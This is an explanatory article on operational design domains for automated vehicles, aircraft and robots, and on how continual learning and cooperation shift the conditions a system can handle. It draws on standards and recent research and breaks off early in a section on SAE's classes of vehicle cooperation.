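# Operational design domains that shift when AI systems learn or collaborate

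## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. The idea comes from automated driving. ASAM, the Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems, gives two typical examples in a concept paper for a language to describe ODDs. A system that takes over driving on motorways might have an ODD of four-lane divided motorways in dry weather. A slow shuttle might have an ODD of fixed routes through a town, including pedestrians and cyclists. ODDs often include speed limits too. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, uses an ODD of motorways without pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h.

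Nobody expects such a system to work everywhere. Drivers use the ODD to decide when to switch the system on, testers use it to choose which situations to try, and regulators use it to determine which conditions the manufacturer's safety evidence must cover.

ASAM wants the definition to stay valid for the vehicle's whole lifetime, which is reasonable as long as the system stays as it was when engineers tested it. But some systems keep learning after release, and others depend on the changing abilities of nearby vehicles, roadside equipment or other software. In both cases, the conditions the system can handle may change while the written definition stays the same. Somebody then has to notice the change, limit it, explain it and decide whether to approve it.

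### Road vehicles

Most later standards repeat the definition in J3016, a document from the engineering standards body SAE International. It defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These include limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road, but SAE leaves the list open. Each feature has its own ODD, so a car with a motorway feature and a parking feature has two. A motorway feature that works by day and by night has a single ODD that includes both, and ASAM considers it a mistake to speak of a day ODD and a night ODD.

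Shakeri objects that SAE never defined "operating condition" or "restriction", and instead defines an ODD in terms of attributes. An attribute is anything about the surroundings or the operation that can take different values, such as the type of road, the presence of pedestrians or the permitted speed. If attribute $A_i$ takes its values from a set $D_i$, then every conceivable situation is a point in the product $D_1 \times D_2 \times \dots \times D_n$, and a particular vehicle's ODD is a region of that space, defined by statements about single attributes. The 60 km/h example uses three statements: road type = motorway, pedestrians present = false, speed < 60 km/h. The vehicle is inside its ODD when all of its statements are true at the given time and place.

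Shakeri also distinguishes the region from the text that describes it. The text is a finite list of statements, while the region may contain infinitely many situations and changes whenever the sensors or the design change. On this view, an engineer who replaces a camera changes the ODD even if nobody edits the text.

For the choice of attributes there is an international standard, ISO 34503, which ISO (2023) wrote mainly for driving systems of levels 3 and 4, those that drive by themselves under some conditions but not all. (A level 5 system would work everywhere, so its ODD has no limits.) ISO sorts attributes into three groups:

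- Scenery: whatever stays in place, such as zones, lanes, junctions, signs and road surface. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery, since they change state but do not travel.
- Environmental conditions: temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light, and connectivity.
- Dynamic elements: the other road users, and the vehicle itself.

A developer then includes values, excludes them, or allows them on a condition. The list covers connectivity as well as rainfall, so a stretch of road can fall outside a vehicle's ODD when a radio link fails, even if a person at the roadside could see no change.

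As ISO acknowledges, an ODD definition will not in practice cover everything that a vehicle may meet. ASAM settles for completeness relative to a list of attributes that the developer chooses. The developer classifies every item on the list as either inside or outside the ODD. If nobody thought to list an attribute, the vehicle can encounter it while still formally within its ODD.

### Weld seams, trains and general-purpose models

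An ODD need not describe roads, weather and traffic. The *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, a competition in automatic weld inspection, defines the ODD as the set of input images for which the software must return an answer. Luminosity must be between 60 and 140 lumens. The seam may be rotated in the image by up to 30 degrees either way, and the part may be shifted by up to 5 mm, according to the summary of the same case by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. The challenge also allows blur from the vibration of the production line to vary, but doesn't specify by how much.

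Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, would like to see the same practice in every application of AI. They can point to a 2025 German specification for ODDs in rail, which covers AI systems where SAE covered driving automation. They argue for the practice but do not report a trial of it. When input data drift away from the training data, a team may have to retrain the model, and the ODD then needs change management too, which they describe as slow and expensive.

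Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, had already extended the idea to AI systems in general, including large models such as GPT-3. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks as a whole. Aviation authorities, for comparison, certify a particular aircraft design for particular requirements, never a generic vehicle. Khlaaf therefore recommends that assessors of AI state the use first and then examine the risks within it, one application at a time. Khlaaf's ODD has five categories: the application (such as law or health care), the users and other people involved, the "vector" or part of the system through which harm can arise or spread, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake.

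Unlike "speed below 60 km/h", protected characteristics and assets describe who or what might be harmed, rather than a condition the system operates in. Most entries in these categories are also just names, with no range attached. An assessor can use them to look for hazards in one application, as Khlaaf intends, but a program could not use them to decide whether a given request to a language model lies inside the domain.

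Two papers use the term just as broadly. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) treats an ODD as the target environment of an AI system, with driving as the main example. Developers normally write down the limits and then collect data to match, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives the limits from the data. The declared limits are then based on evidence, but only as far as the data represent the conditions that the system will meet.

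### Two levels in aviation

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the operational domain (OD), which covers the operating conditions of the whole AI-based system, from the operational design domain (ODD), which is a finer description for the learned part alone. EASA separates the two because engineers already record operating conditions for aircraft systems, but too coarsely to guide the selection of training data. The ODD gives a range and a distribution for each parameter, and specifies where one parameter's range depends on another's value.

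The ODD includes a distribution as well as parameter ranges because a learned model's measured accuracy holds only for data from the same distribution as the data used to measure it. A learned component can therefore drift out of its ODD while every parameter stays in range. For example, if steep climbs within the permitted range were rare in the training data but become common in service, the accuracy measured in testing no longer applies.

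Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, defined both levels for PYCASX, a research system that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. In the OD, both aircraft fly between 10,000 and 66,000 feet. The neural network that gives vertical advice uses the difference in height between the aircraft instead of absolute altitude, and its ODD limits that difference to 10,000 feet either way. This limit is consistent with the specification's maximum vertical speed of 5,000 feet per minute and its horizon of 60 seconds before the aircraft come too close. If one climbs and the other descends at full rate, they cover 10,000 feet between them in that minute. The finer ODD also drops latitude and longitude, and adds GPS error and the pilot's reaction time.

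Werner and colleagues set both of these to zero, following earlier research for the reaction time. No human pilot reacts in zero seconds, so enforcing that entry literally would put every crewed flight outside the domain. It is better read as a simplification that someone will have to remove before the system flies.

They also compare their ODD with an older one for the same task, from a research consortium called MLEAP. The older ODD has six attributes, against sixteen in their own ODD for horizontal advice. It leaves out the type of aircraft, so it included helicopters by omission. EASA uses the term "novelty" for data that expose such a gap, meaning data that lie within the ODD as written but would lie outside it if the missing parameter were included.

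EASA (2026) has since released another issue of the guidance for comment, adding reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems to its scope.

The vocabulary does not carry over between industries. As Werner and colleagues point out, what the car industry calls an ODD corresponds to EASA's OD. "Operational domain" has other meanings again elsewhere:

| Source | Meaning of "operational domain" |
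|---|---|
| EASA | The operating conditions of the whole AI-based system, from which the ODD of the learned part derives |
| ISO | Any set of operating conditions, real or synthetic, for whatever purpose |
| ASAM | The world as it actually is, which may differ from the ODD |
| Shakeri | The attributes of the physical surroundings in which vehicles move; each ODD is a subset |

From here on OD has EASA's meaning.

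### Declaration, competence and current conditions

Much of the confusion about changing domains comes from using one word for three things. The first is the ODD, which is a declaration. The second is the set of conditions around the system at this moment, which ISO calls the current operational domain. The third is the set of conditions in which the system actually performs to the required standard, whatever anyone has declared. This set can be called the competence region, since neither of those terms covers it, and nor does ISO's target operational domain. The target operational domain is the set of conditions in the place where someone intends to deploy the system, and it may be wider or narrower than the ODD.

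Ideally the ODD lies wholly inside the competence region, with some margin. If current conditions are inside the competence region but outside the ODD, the system has to stop even though it could cope, and some service is lost. The consequences are much worse when conditions are inside the ODD but outside the competence region. The system will then fail to perform in conditions its makers have vouched for, and checking those conditions against the declared ODD will not reveal the problem.

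A motorway feature might have an ODD that includes only dry roads in daylight. Three quite different events could lead someone to say that "the ODD has changed".

One way an ODD can change is that the manufacturer revises the declaration. For example, the manufacturer tests the feature at night, likes the results and adds darkness to the ODD. The new document takes effect without any change to the car or the road.

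In another case, the system's competence changes while its declared domain stays the same. A software update might make the feature worse at recognising lorries in low sun, or a period of learning might make it better. The declared domain is still "dry roads in daylight" and the road is still dry, but the set of situations the car can handle differs from the one the testers measured.

Conditions can also leave the domain, for example when it starts to rain. The declaration and the car's abilities haven't changed, but the car needs a fallback at once. It either hands over to a driver or carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as coming to a stop.

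Each of these events needs its own remedy. When rain takes the system outside its ODD, the system has to react within seconds. A revision of the ODD needs evidence and someone with the authority to sign it. A change in competence needs new measurements, and it is the hardest of the three to notice. A domain monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the system is still within its limits, will miss the change if it only compares the weather and the road with the written ODD. One event can also lead to another. Frequent exits in rain may lead engineers to retrain the feature on wet roads, which changes its competence, and some months later they may revise the written ODD to match.

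Blurring is different from movement, since a competence region can shift by an amount that engineers have measured precisely. A boundary is blurred when nobody can say where competence ends, even if the declared limit is sharp. In the weld inspection, an image with a luminosity of 60 is in the domain and one of 59 is out, but the neural network's error rate probably climbs gradually rather than jumping at that number, and climbs sooner when the image is also tilted and blurred. Such combinations are also hard to write down. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their tables cannot express a limit on one parameter that depends on several others, so the format can represent only the union of all the permitted ranges.

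### The ODD as a property of every system

Some writers on self-adaptive software, which switches between prepared configurations as conditions change, use the term in a way that sits closer to competence than to declaration. Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, define the ODD of a system $S$ as a set of working points:

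$$ODD_S = \{(u, c) \mid (u, c) \text{ satisfies } (R, B, C)_S,\ c \in C,\ u \in U\}$$

Here $c$ is an operational context from the set $C$ of contexts in which the system should operate. The utility $u$, from the set $U$ of possible utilities, measures how well the system serves its requirements in that context. $R$ stands for the requirements, and $B$ for the constraints its builders had to respect. A working point belongs to the ODD if the system can deliver that much utility in that context and still satisfy all three.

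Their example is a network of battery-powered sensors that send readings by radio to a central gateway. Utility is the number of data packets per second, and context is the level of radio interference. On their scale, interference increases as the figure falls from 0 towards −30 dB. The design supports 30 packets per second down to −10 dB; below that, the maximum declines to 10 at −30 dB. So 20 packets per second is inside the ODD at −5 dB but outside it at −30 dB. Whether the network can work at −30 dB therefore depends on how much work it has to do, which the driving definitions leave implicit.

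The ODD also depends on how the system is configured. At maximum transmission power, the network can deliver 5 packets at −28 dB, but its batteries last only one to three years. At −5 dB, minimum power is enough for the same traffic, and the batteries last five to eight years. Each power setting covers its own part of the plane, and the whole system's ODD is the union of these parts.

Weyns and Andersson hold that every computing system has an ODD by virtue of its design, whether or not anyone has written it down, just as every program has an architecture. In SAE's usage, the ODD depends on what the designers intended. A manufacturer can therefore shrink an ODD in SAE's sense by amending a document, whereas an inherent ODD changes only when someone alters the system, its requirements or its constraints. For example, if the operator of the sensor network raises the acceptable minimum from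 5 packets to 15, the network is good enough in fewer contexts, although no device has changed. The same holds for any competence region, since "good enough" is part of its definition.

They also acknowledge that such an ODD may be impossible to determine in full. Tests cover only the points that testers have tried. A neural network will also produce predictions for inputs unlike any in its training set, and it may not be feasible to guarantee how accurate those predictions are. On their account, a system with learned parts has an inherent ODD even if nobody knows its limits. They need the concept for a proposal they call self-evolution, in which a running system extends itself to conditions outside its original design. They describe parts of that proposal as speculative.

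### Learning, agents and collaboration

Developers often freeze a model at the end of development, which EASA calls offline learning. In continual learning, the model keeps learning from a sequence of new data or tasks, sometimes after deployment. This can happen in batches, as when a company collects data from its vehicles, retrains the model and sends out an update. In online learning, the system updates itself during operation, in the extreme case after every example. EASA treats "online" and "continual" as synonyms, but the difference matters for safety because batch updates can be tested before release, while online learning has no pause for testing unless engineers build one in. With either method, a model can lose earlier abilities as it acquires new ones, which is called forgetting, so its competence region may shrink in some areas while it grows in others.

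An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Examples include a warehouse robot and a language model that can search the web or send messages. An agent can delegate a task to another agent, along with some authority to carry it out. What the first agent can accomplish then depends partly on the competence of the second, which someone else may have built and may change without notice.

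EASA distinguishes between cooperation and collaboration when people work with AI. In cooperation, the system helps a person achieve that person's own goal, and the division of tasks is fixed beforehand. In collaboration, both work towards a shared goal and can redistribute tasks in real time. EASA's example is a descent in which the system manages the aircraft's speed while the pilot manages attitude and trim. Whether they can manage that descent in a strong crosswind depends on who has which task at the time, and limits on wind and altitude alone do not capture that.

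## How continual learning moves the limits of what a system can handle

### One update, step by step

Every update to a system that keeps learning can change its competence region. Suppose a car's vision network works by day, at night and in rain, and its engineers want it to do better at night. They train it on images from night drives, adjusting its parameters slightly after each image to reduce the error. The network uses the same parameters in rain, but the new images contain no rain, so the training doesn't measure how the adjustments affect performance there. The network improves at night and may get better or worse in other conditions.

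Let $a(c)$ be the system's score in condition $c$, and $q$ the pass mark. The competence region is then $C = \{c \mid a(c) \ge q\}$, and one update turns the old region into

$$C_{\text{new}} = (C_{\text{old}} \setminus L) \cup G$$

$L$ contains the conditions whose score fell below $q$, and $G$ contains those whose score rose from below $q$ to at least $q$. Tests on the new task cover only the conditions that the new data came from. $L$ can lie anywhere in the old region, so the engineers also have to repeat the old tests to find it.

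Here is an invented example with a pass mark of 90:

| Condition | Score before | Score after | In the competence region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 95 | 99 | Before and after |
| Night | 91 | 96 | Before and after |
| Rain | 91 | 86 | Before only |
| Average | 92.3 | 93.7 | |

The average score rises after the update, and a test on night images alone would show a gain of five points. But the system no longer passes in rain, and it has gained no new conditions because it already passed in both day and night. If the written ODD still includes rain, the car will keep driving in it, and the update may also have left its domain monitor out of date.

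The loss is even harder to see in an average weighted by use. If 60% of driving happens by day, 30% at night and 10% in rain, the weighted score climbs from 93.4 to 96.8. The effect on the region also depends on the pass mark. With a mark of 95, only day belonged to the old region, so the same update adds night and removes nothing. Forgetting moves the boundary only when a score crosses the mark. If the daytime score later slipped from 99 to 95, that would also be forgetting, but day would stay in the region with a mark of 90.

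Small losses add up over several updates. A rule that no score may fall by more than one point per update would let the rain score fall from 91 to 89 in two updates, so engineers have to compare each new score with the pass mark as well as with the previous version. Errors in observations or feedback can also persist through updates, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*. Repeating every old test after every update would catch all this, but Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, consider it often impractical because it needs too much computing, takes too long, or requires data that is no longer accessible.

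### Three types of continual learning

How far the old test results still apply depends on what the system is learning. Researchers distinguish three types of continual learning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compare them using images of handwritten digits. They split the ten digits at random into five pairs, each with one odd and one even digit, and train a network on one pair after another.

In domain-incremental learning, a system learns to do the same task on new kinds of input. For example, a network might learn to classify digits as odd or even, first with 0 and 1, then with 2 and 3. Similarly, a car might learn to find lanes by day and then at night. The limits of what the system can handle shift along the kinds of conditions that an ODD lists, so engineers can compare the old and new limits condition by condition.

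In class-incremental learning, the set of possible answers grows. A network learning to name digits must choose from all the digits it has learned so far. Conditions can drop out of the competence region without changing themselves, because each old input now has more possible wrong answers. For example, a detector that used to choose between pedestrians and cyclists may start to label some pedestrians as e-scooter riders after learning that third class. The requirement has changed along with the network, so a good score on the old two-way choice is weak evidence about performance on the three-way one.

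In task-incremental learning, the system receives the task's identity along with each input. If the network is told that an image shows either a 2 or a 3, it only has to choose between those two. Each task has its own boundary, which makes it easier to learn a new task without disturbing the others. But each boundary depends on the identity being correct. If a warehouse robot gets the current product line from a planning program, one wrong message can put the robot outside its competence region, even though the shelves, the lighting and the robot itself have not changed.

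In the digit experiments, all the continual-learning methods kept their earlier performance in the task-incremental setting, but average accuracy fell in the other two settings as tasks accumulated. Class-incremental learning was also extremely hard for every method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

### A sorting robot that learns from a person

Engineers prepare the training data in these examples, but some robots learn online from a person who works beside them. The division of labour between the two then also determines what the robot learns. In the doctoral thesis *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Rimawi (2025) studied one such system, CORAL, which the research institute Fraunhofer Italia designed.

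Objects arrive on a conveyor belt, and either a robot arm or a person puts each one into a red, green or blue box. A camera photographs the object, software extracts a histogram of its colours, and a classifier estimates the probability of each box. If the highest probability reaches a threshold $K$, the arm places the object by itself. Otherwise the person places it, and the classifier updates itself on that single example. For $n$ classes the threshold is

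$$K = \frac{1}{n} + 0.5 \times 10^{-(\lfloor \log_{10} n \rfloor + 1)}$$

With three boxes this comes to about 0.38, slightly above the one-in-three probability of a pure guess.

Rimawi measures performance as the share of the last five objects that the robot handled alone. Each experiment starts with an untrained classifier. After a steady phase of 30 objects, Rimawi switches off the lamp above the belt. The colours fade, the classifier's probabilities drop and the person has to step in. Rimawi switches the lamp back on once the robot has recovered in the dark or has failed to recover for long enough.

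The thesis compares CORAL's own threshold rule with three policies that choose between robot and person after performance has dropped. These policies balance quick recovery against carbon dioxide emissions and the amount of human work. One uses a weighted sum, another treats the two aims as players in a game, and the last uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which choices work best. Rimawi ran each policy once on the real robot:

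| Policy | Handled alone, lamp on | Lamp off | Lamp on again | Recovered in the dark? | Recovered after the lamp came back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL's own rule | 79% | 53% | 49% | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted sum | 87% | 76% | 39% | No | No |
| Game | 84% | 74% | 43% | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 91% | 58% | Yes | No |

In all four runs, the robot did a smaller share of the work after the lamp came back on than it had done in the dark. Rimawi attributes this second drop to the classifier forgetting how to sort bright images while it learned to sort dark ones. In terms of the formula, dark images entered the region and bright images left it. In the three runs with extra policies, part of the drop may have come from CORAL returning to its own rule for the final phase, but the run without any extra policy had a second drop too.

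An ODD specifying a range of light levels would not have revealed the problem, because the lamp only restored the conditions in which the robot had first learned to sort.

Single runs on a robot are too few to rank the policies, so Rimawi also simulated each one a hundred times with artificially darkened images. Recovery took an average of 138 objects with CORAL's own rule, 122 with the weighted sum, 118 with the game and 115 with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore needed about 17% fewer objects than CORAL's rule. In a second series, which simulated an attacker who alters the colour histograms, all four policies recovered within 62 to 65 objects, so the choice of policy made almost no difference.

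Rimawi also switched repeatedly between normal and disrupted images. Without support, every switch caused another drop, including each return to normal, and the drops got worse over time. Reinforcement learning reduced the swings in and out of the acceptable range. The thesis's fluctuation measure fell from 0.35 to 0.04 in the first disruption and from 1.4 to 0.03 in the last phase. The policy achieves this by treating the return of normal conditions as another disruption. It helps the robot relearn quickly but doesn't prevent the forgetting.

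A bigger problem is that these results count the objects the robot handled alone, whether or not it chose the right box. A probability of 0.39 for red is enough for the arm to act, even though red is more likely wrong than right by the classifier's estimate. The 91% in the dark may therefore reflect competence, overconfidence or both. Under CORAL's rule, a confident mistake also goes uncorrected, because the person supplies a label only when the probability is below the threshold.

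Collaboration also affects the boundary directly. As long as the person can still tell the colours apart, the robot and the person can sort objects in the dark from the start. The pair's competence region can therefore stay the same while the robot's own region shrinks, because the person does more of the work. An ODD for such a pair should state how much human help it assumes.

### The case for learning after release

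CORAL had problems because the old conditions came back. Often they don't, which causes a different problem for frozen systems. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that many systems trained by reinforcement learning should never stop learning. Developers usually train such a system, freeze it and release it, as happened with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. They retrain it when its performance has declined far enough. This works if the system can reach the best possible behaviour during training, as with a checkers program that has solved the game and has nothing left to learn.

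Most systems face a world too complex for their model to represent or for any training phase to explore. Many get feedback after release, such as clicks, completed rides or accepted suggestions. Behdin and colleagues call this combination "measurable deployment". They argue that no behaviour such a system can reach is best for every situation it will meet, so a system that keeps using the feedback will outperform one that stops.

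They give four reasons why conditions after release keep changing:

- The system's own actions change its surroundings. A service that keeps recommending one kind of film changes what its users like.
- Outside factors change them too, such as seasons, markets and ageing hardware.
- Goals change when a company sets new priorities or a regulator adds a safety constraint.
- Situations arise that the training data did not contain, including rare and very costly ones.

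In their own experiment, a program has to swing a simulated pendulum upright. In one version the joint rusts, so friction grows throughout a run of 250,000 steps. One program kept learning, and every 30,000 steps the experimenters saved a frozen copy of it for comparison. With a clean joint, the later frozen copies did as well as the learner. With the rusting joint, they got worse because they had never learned the stronger pushes that a stiff joint needs. The learner stayed close to the best achievable performance. The same pattern appeared over 30 runs.

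Two commercial systems support the argument. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect data on which suggestions users accept, update the model and release it again, all within one and a half to two hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that matches drivers with passengers and learns from the outcomes of its decisions. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. The system enabled drivers to complete millions more rides a year, shortened passengers' waits and increased annual revenue by more than $30 million.

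Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed system is not a safe alternative in a changing world, because it either gets worse or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. This is a strong answer to the objection that engineers can test a fixed system exhaustively and record how it fails, because test results go out of date when conditions change, even if the software doesn't. In the pendulum experiment, the frozen program's competence region stays the same, but conditions move outside it as the joint rusts.

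However, the experiment favours continual learning. Apart from noise, friction only increases, so the learner never has to deal with a clean joint again, and forgetting how to do so doesn't hurt its performance. In other settings old conditions can return, as when roads dry after rain or when CORAL's lamp came back on. A system that adapts to the latest conditions may then do worse than one that stayed as it was.

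The production figures are also averages. A 28% higher acceptance rate is compatible with worse suggestions in some rarely used programming language, just as an average of 93.7 was compatible with losing the ability to handle rain. This hardly matters for Cursor Tab, because a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, but passengers can't ignore a car's mistake on a wet bend.

Continual learning gives up a fixed version that somebody has tested. Evidence about performance applies to one particular set of parameters. If a vehicle has updated itself thousands of times since the test, the test report describes a system that no longer exists, and accident investigators may be unable to reconstruct the version that was running at the time. Behdin and colleagues recommend treating saved models as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts", with continuous monitoring and a fallback policy in case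 the learner goes wrong. Lyft tested its system by alternating between the new and the old policy in live operation before the worldwide release. The fallback policy and Lyft's test both depend on keeping an older version that people trust.

Learning in batches is a middle option between staying frozen and always learning. Cursor Tab learns this way, so its developers could test each release, as long as the tests take only minutes. Lyft's system learns online, so any assurance that it still handles old conditions has to come from a limit on the learning itself.

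### Keeping an update inside a certified region

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose a limit of this kind. They look for a set of parameter values that all meet a given requirement, then let training change the model's parameters freely within that set. The guarantee holds for any new data and any training algorithm.

Write the model's parameters as a vector $\theta$ with $p$ entries. A specification function $\phi(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the model does on input $x$ with correct answer $y$. In the experiments, the average of $\phi$ is one minus the accuracy. A connected set $T \subseteq \mathbb{R}^p$ that contains the current parameters is a locally invariant domain if

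$$\forall \theta' \in T: \quad \mathbb{E}_{P(X,Y)}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the old data and $\delta$ the highest acceptable average. To protect a score of 90 in rain, for example, $P$ would be the distribution of rain images and $\delta$ would be 0.1. (Despite the name, this "domain" is a region of parameter values, whereas an ODD is a region of operating conditions.) The current model has to meet the requirement to begin with, or no such set exists.

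The set that contains only the current parameters qualifies, but it leaves no room for learning, so the method seeks the largest possible $T$. Finding the best set of any shape is intractable, so the method mainly uses boxes, which give each parameter a lower and an upper limit. Training on the new task proceeds as usual, but after each step the program projects the parameters back into the box by resetting any parameter that has passed a limit to that limit.

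Showing that every point in the box meets the requirement is hard because a box contains infinitely many models. The certificate relies on interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network's calculation with a range. For example, a tiny model might have one input, $x = 2$, and two classes. If the weight for the correct class lies between 0.9 and 1.1, its score lies between 1.8 and 2.2. If the weight for the wrong class lies between 0.5 and 0.8, its score lies between 1.0 and 1.6. The correct class's lowest score, 1.8, is above the wrong class's highest, 1.6, so every model in this box classifies the example correctly. If the upper limit of the second weight were 0.95, the wrong class could score 1.9 and the certificate for this example would fail.

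In a real network, the program passes such ranges from layer to layer, then checks whether the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class. The share of test examples that pass this check is a lower bound on the accuracy of every model in the box. The calculation takes at most four times as much compute as running the network normally.

To find a large box, an optimiser alternates between widening the limits and raising a penalty when the requirement is in danger. It maximises

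$$|T(\alpha)| + \lambda\Big(\delta - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_{\text{IBP}}(T(\alpha), x_i, y_i)\Big)$$

over the limits $\alpha$, while it adjusts the penalty weight $\lambda \ge 0$ in the opposite direction. $|T(\alpha)|$ is the size of the box, and $\phi_{\text{IBP}}$ is the worst case according to the interval calculation. Accuracy jumps from right to wrong and gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so the search uses a smooth substitute. The final certificate uses true accuracy.

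A test set is only a sample, so the certificate also needs a safety margin. For a score between 0 and 1, $N$ independent test examples and a permitted failure probability $\beta$, the measured worst case must satisfy

$$\hat{\phi}_N \le \delta - \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 examples and $\beta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.039. Certifying 90% accuracy in rain would therefore require a worst-case accuracy of about 93.9% on the sample. With 10,000 examples, 91.2% would be enough.

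Each task the system learns gets its own box, and the parameters have to stay where all the boxes overlap. A new task can therefore only reduce the room for learning. If developers have kept some old data, they can compute a new box around the latest parameters. In the class-incremental digit test, the version with 15,000 stored examples did better than A-GEM, an established method that also stores old data.

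A box's size was a poor measure of its usefulness, because as the optimiser ran on, it widened the limits of parameters that hardly mattered and kept the important ones almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes and choose among them during training. They also tried "lookahead" data, a small sample from the next task, to identify the parameters needed for that task. In a class-incremental test with digits, the plain method reached an accuracy of 0.20 on the second task. With lookahead data and 82.5% of the parameters frozen, accuracy rose to 0.73. The best result without lookahead was 0.39, and with lookahead but 95% of the parameters frozen, accuracy fell to 0.07 or less. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

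On digits and photographs, the method was generally competitive with established ways of reducing forgetting. Of those, only InterContiNet, an earlier interval method, offers comparable guarantees. Training on two tasks with digits took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for plain training and 70 for InterContiNet. On the photographs, the certified accuracy in the domain-incremental setting was lower than the accuracy that methods without guarantees achieved. This is normal for a worst-case bound, but it means a developer may only be able to certify a pass mark well below the system's real performance.

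The researchers also updated classifiers of hate speech and of sentiment in several languages. These classifiers used large language models to turn text into numbers, and the certificates gave useful minimum accuracies on the original task. But the language models stayed frozen, and only a single layer on top of them learned. The photograph tests likewise updated only the last part of the network. These results therefore don't show that retraining a whole large model can be certified. The interval bounds get looser as networks get deeper and wider, and the early layers contribute most to this, so in a deep network the box may leave those layers hardly any room to change.

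If $S$ is the set of conditions that have their own certified requirement, the method ensures, up to the chosen failure probability, that $L$ contains nothing from $S$. The certificate applies to every model in the box, which also eases the problem of versions because it no longer matters exactly which one is running. But conditions outside $S$ have no protection. The updated network from the invented example would meet a requirement of 90% on an equal mix of day, night and rain, since its average is 93.7%. Rain needs its own requirement, and somebody has to think of it and have the images to test it. The guarantee also assumes that future rain looks like the rain in the sample. It does not cover the new task, which the model may fail to learn if the box is too small.

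### Freezing the model and storing new skills separately

A more direct way to protect old abilities is to freeze the whole model and store whatever it learns somewhere else. Singh, Pancholi and colleagues built robots this way in *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026). The work comes from the company Skylark Labs, with co-authors from Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley.

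The frozen part perceives the scene, plans the task and controls the robot. New skills go into a separate memory as "capsules". For example, a capsule for grasping a cup contains the movement from one successful grasp, the positions of key points on the cup, and a code for the kind of situation the capsule applies to. When the cup is somewhere else, the robot shifts and rotates the stored movement to match. Before moving, it checks whether the new movement is feasible and free of collisions, and afterwards it uses its sensors to check whether the grasp worked.

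The robot saves an adapted movement to its memory as a new capsule if the movement succeeds when the frozen model has low confidence and the situation is near the edge of what a stored capsule covers. Saving it requires no retraining or human label and does not change the frozen model or any existing capsule.

Singh and colleagues tested whether this prevents forgetting by taking a simulated robot through five environments in succession and retesting it on the earlier ones each time. They compared it with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters, and with MemoryVLA, which gives a robot a memory of past episodes:

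| | Field-adaptive model | LoRA | MemoryVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in a new environment (percentage points) | +12.8 | +11.8 | +6.5 |
| Average change in earlier environments (percentage points) | −0.5 | −11.4 | −3.5 |
| Earlier tasks that lost more than 5 points | 2.1% | 34.7% | 10.8% |

LoRA's losses grew with every step, from 4.7 points after the second environment to 18.2 after the fifth. The last row of the table is the most useful for determining a competence region because it counts individual tasks, which an average could hide. Even so, a task that started just above the pass mark could fall out of the region after losing less than 5 points.

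This test of retention took place only in simulation. On five real platforms, including a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a drone, the growing memory raised the success rate for individual skills from 74.0% to 87.9%, but the gain for whole tasks was only 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points. An ODD usually concerns whole tasks, so the whole-task gain better indicates how far the boundary moved.

The gains are also limited to tasks close to what the robot can already do. A new capsule can extend the grasp from cups to a thermos flask, but a robot with no relevant skill learns nothing from an entirely new kind of situation. Within a family of skills, the limits can still expand gradually, because each success at the edge becomes the starting point for the next. The robot's competence at these new tasks depends on whether the sensor check was right to count each attempt as a success, and Singh and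 colleagues do not report how often that check is wrong.

Unlike a certified box, a frozen model needs no proof that its parameters still meet the requirement, because they never change. But the robot's behaviour also depends on its memory, which does change. To keep the memory within a fixed size, the system merges similar capsules and deletes those that go unused for too long. It considers how much each capsule adds to coverage, but it keeps capsules mainly because they are used often, so skills for rare conditions are the most likely to be lost. A robot could lose a way of walking on ice over the summer even though its frozen model is still the one engineers tested, so they need to retest the memory.

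## How cooperation between vehicles and roads widens and narrows their domains

A vehicle's competence region can change without any learning or other change to its software if the vehicle relies partly on systems outside it. A car that receives images of the next bend from a roadside camera can take the bend faster than its own sensors would allow, as long as the camera and the radio link both work.

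### Four classes of cooperation

SAE's standard J3216 sorts cooperation into four classes. Kulmala (2022), in *Distributed ODD Awareness Framework*, summarises them with these examples:

| Class | What the participants exchange | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A: status sharing | Where they are and what they perceive | A vehicle's position and speed; the current phase of a traffic light |
| B: intent sharing | What they plan to do | The time until the light changes; a wish to change lanes |
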